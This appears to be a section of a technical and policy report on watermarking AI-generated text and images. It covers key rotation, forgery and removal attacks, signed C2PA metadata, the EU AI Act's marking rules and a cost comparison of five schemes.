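
Randomizing the keys had little effect on how easily paraphrasing removed the watermark. An ordinary paraphrasing model removed SelfHash from 2% of texts with one key and 1% with four. A stronger version, which uses estimated green lists to avoid green tokens, removed it from 90% with one key and 88% with four.

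Tripwire-WM accepted at most 3.1 percentage points fewer edited images than the sign watermark alone. SemBind's largest loss was 23.9 points, on blurred images. Signature schemes for text lose the most, because a single edit to the signed block breaks an ordinary signature.

### Changing keys, and why old ones stay in use

A provider can make it harder for attackers to learn to forge its watermark by rotating keys, which means replacing the key after every N outputs. An attacker then has at most N samples of each key to learn from. However, texts and images made with earlier keys remain in circulation, so the detector has to check for every key the provider has used.

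Every old key also raises the detection threshold. If a provider changes its green-list key every week and wants to recognise two years of output, the detector must try 104 keys. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each key may flag only about one human text in 10,000, which raises the z threshold from 2.33 to about 3.73. A 200-token text with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list then needs 73 green tokens to be flagged, instead of 65.

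Choosing N is also hard because, as Aremu and colleagues point out, a provider can only set it against the best attack known at the time. In their tests on a single SelfHash key, no more than 9% of forgeries succeeded when the attacker had up to 100 responses, and 79% succeeded with 10,000. Even rotating after every 100 responses may not be safe, since the reinforcement-learning attack by Huang and colleagues needed only 100 paraphrases to forge a simpler green list more than half the time.

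Very frequent key rotation makes the watermark harder to detect. A provider that answers a million prompts a day and changes keys after every 100 would use 3.65 million keys in a year. The detection threshold would rise to about 5.8, and a 200-token text would need 86 green tokens to reach it. The earlier example text, which had 80 and scored 4.9, would no longer be detected.

Rotation also does not stop an attacker from using a key they have already learned, because the detector still accepts that key and cannot tell when a text was written. The randomized-key defence does not depend on limiting N, but Aremu and colleagues note that providers may still have to rotate keys if one leaks or if attackers learn to sort outputs by key.

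Old keys are less of a problem with cryptographic watermarks. A signature almost never verifies under the wrong public key, so checking a hundred old keys takes longer but adds practically no false positives. Wang and colleagues set the PRC detector to flag at most one unmarked image in a million, and a hundred keys at that setting would together flag at most one in 10,000.

Tripwire-WM needs a 32-bit serial number for each image, and the provider's servers must never use the same number twice under one key. This limits each key to about 4.3 billion images, so a provider generating ten million images a day would need a new key after about 14 months. The provider also has to protect the hashing network. If the network leaked, the provider could train a new one for future images, but it would still need the old one to check earlier images.

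### What large providers use

The best-known commercial watermarks do not rely on hardness assumptions. In March 2025, Cloudflare described state-of-the-art watermarks, such as Google's SynthID and Meta's Video Seal, as often based on deep learning. In such a system, one neural network writes a signature into the content and another reads it, and developers train the pair against simulated attacks. This training makes the signature harder to remove, but does not guarantee that it will survive attacks the developers did not simulate.

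Aremu and colleagues list Google's text watermark, which Dathathri and others described in *Nature* in 2024, among the variations of the green list. They write that providers widely deploy such schemes because they are simple, fast and robust, although the schemes lack a proof of unforgeability.

According to Cloudflare, Scott Aaronson proposed the first cryptographic watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI. Simple edits could remove it. Cloudflare called the field promising in 2025 but did not yet know whether it would produce schemes practical enough to deploy.

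### Combining watermarks with signed metadata

Digital signatures are already in use outside the content. Under the C2PA standard, a camera, editing program or AI service attaches a signed record to a file, and each later program that changes the file can add its own. Cloudflare's image service, for example, lets customers preserve this chain of records when it compresses their pictures. The chain breaks if any program that changes the file does not support the standard, and anyone can delete the record. A watermark in the pixels can survive when the record is lost, so the two methods complement each other.

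Using both a watermark and signed metadata helps with some forgeries. Suppose a news photographer's camera signs her picture, and a forger imprints an AI company's watermark on a copy. Imprinting changes the pixels, so the camera's signature no longer matches the copy, but the photographer can still show the signed original. Signed metadata helps less when a forger wants to blame a provider for an offensive picture. The forged picture lacks the provider's signature, but so does any image that the provider's model did generate if somebody has removed the metadata.

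### European marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the Commission, about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show compliance, while other providers have to convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

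The law asks for marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Unforgeability is not on the list. No single technique currently meets all four requirements, as Tech Policy Press notes, so the Code generally calls for two layers:

- **Signed metadata.** Signatories must sign and time-stamp the record in a tamper-evident way. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA currently fits this description.
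- **An imperceptible watermark.** For free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, a single layer is enough, and signatories must watermark any text longer than 200 tokens.

The first layer therefore has to resist forgery, but the summaries by Freshfields and IPTC mention no such requirement for the second. The nearest provision is a robustness requirement. According to the law firm PLMJ, marking must survive screenshots, resizing, copying, modification and attempts to hide the content's origin. This protects against removal but not forgery. An earlier draft, according to the law firm E+H in *From “label your deepfakes” to a full content provenance and governance framework*, also required regular adversarial testing and threat models that adapt to new manipulation techniques.

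The 200-token rule favours the green list over the cryptographic text schemes, all of which need much longer texts. The first draft of the Code also required providers to fingerprint or log their outputs "where necessary", but the final version makes this optional. A log could settle whether a provider's model produced a disputed text, though it would reduce privacy somewhat.

Signatories must also offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers must get free access without volume limits, which suggests that providers may limit how often everyone else can use it. Several defences assume that attackers cannot query the detector. Aremu and colleagues measured how often averaging attacks succeed against four randomized keys. At those rates, a forger who can check results would need four to seven attempts on average to find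 a text that passes. The proofs for ideal pseudorandom codes and robust signatures cover attackers who query the detector.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that a user does not have to run every provider's tool in turn. With 19 seconds per inversion, trying ten image detectors would take more than three minutes. Freshfields lists four ways to comply:

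- A standard interface can pass each query to the right provider, which keeps its key.
- A publicly readable "signpost" in the content can name the detector to use. Forging a signpost would only send people to a detector that finds nothing, unless the forger had also forged the watermark.
- A consortium can run one detector for all its members. With secret-key watermarks, it would have to hold every member's key or query each member's system, and a theft of the keys would let the thief forge all the watermarks.
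- Providers can choose another solution that works equally well.

Providers may also let users run the detection tool on their own computers. This is safe for a signature scheme with a public key, but it would reveal the key of a green-list watermark.

### Costs compared

The table compares five approaches. The figures for signatures in text come from the implementation by Fairoze and colleagues, and the other image figures come from tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

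| Cost | Pseudorandom code in images | Signatures in text | Randomized keys | Test for clustered green tokens | Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Signs of the initial latent | Loop that picks tokens | Choice of key and acceptance rule | Nothing in generation | Signs and magnitudes of the latent, plus a trained hashing network |
| Output quality | No measurable change | Ratings too varied to tell | Same as with one key | Unchanged | No measurable change |
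| Generation time | One pass, as usual | About two drafts per hidden bit | One pass, as usual | Unchanged | 6.0 s per image instead of 3.0 s |
| Detection time | About 19 s per image | Signature checks, no model | One test per key, plus one inversion for images | Time to write a comparison text | About 20 s per image |
| Length or entropy needed | Met by any image | About 1,000 tokens | Slightly more than with one key | 1,000 to 3,000 tokens to catch most forgeries | Met by any image |
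| Genuine outputs lost | 9% to 16% after strong blurring | Any whose signed block has been edited, unless another is intact | Up to 3% of texts and 2% of images | About 1% wrongly flagged as forged | Up to 3.1 points more than with the sign watermark alone |
| Secrets to manage | One key | One signing key | Several keys, plus retired ones | The existing key | One key, unique serial numbers and the hashing network |
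| Who can run the detector | Key holder | Anyone | Key holder | Key holder with the model | Holder of the key and the network |
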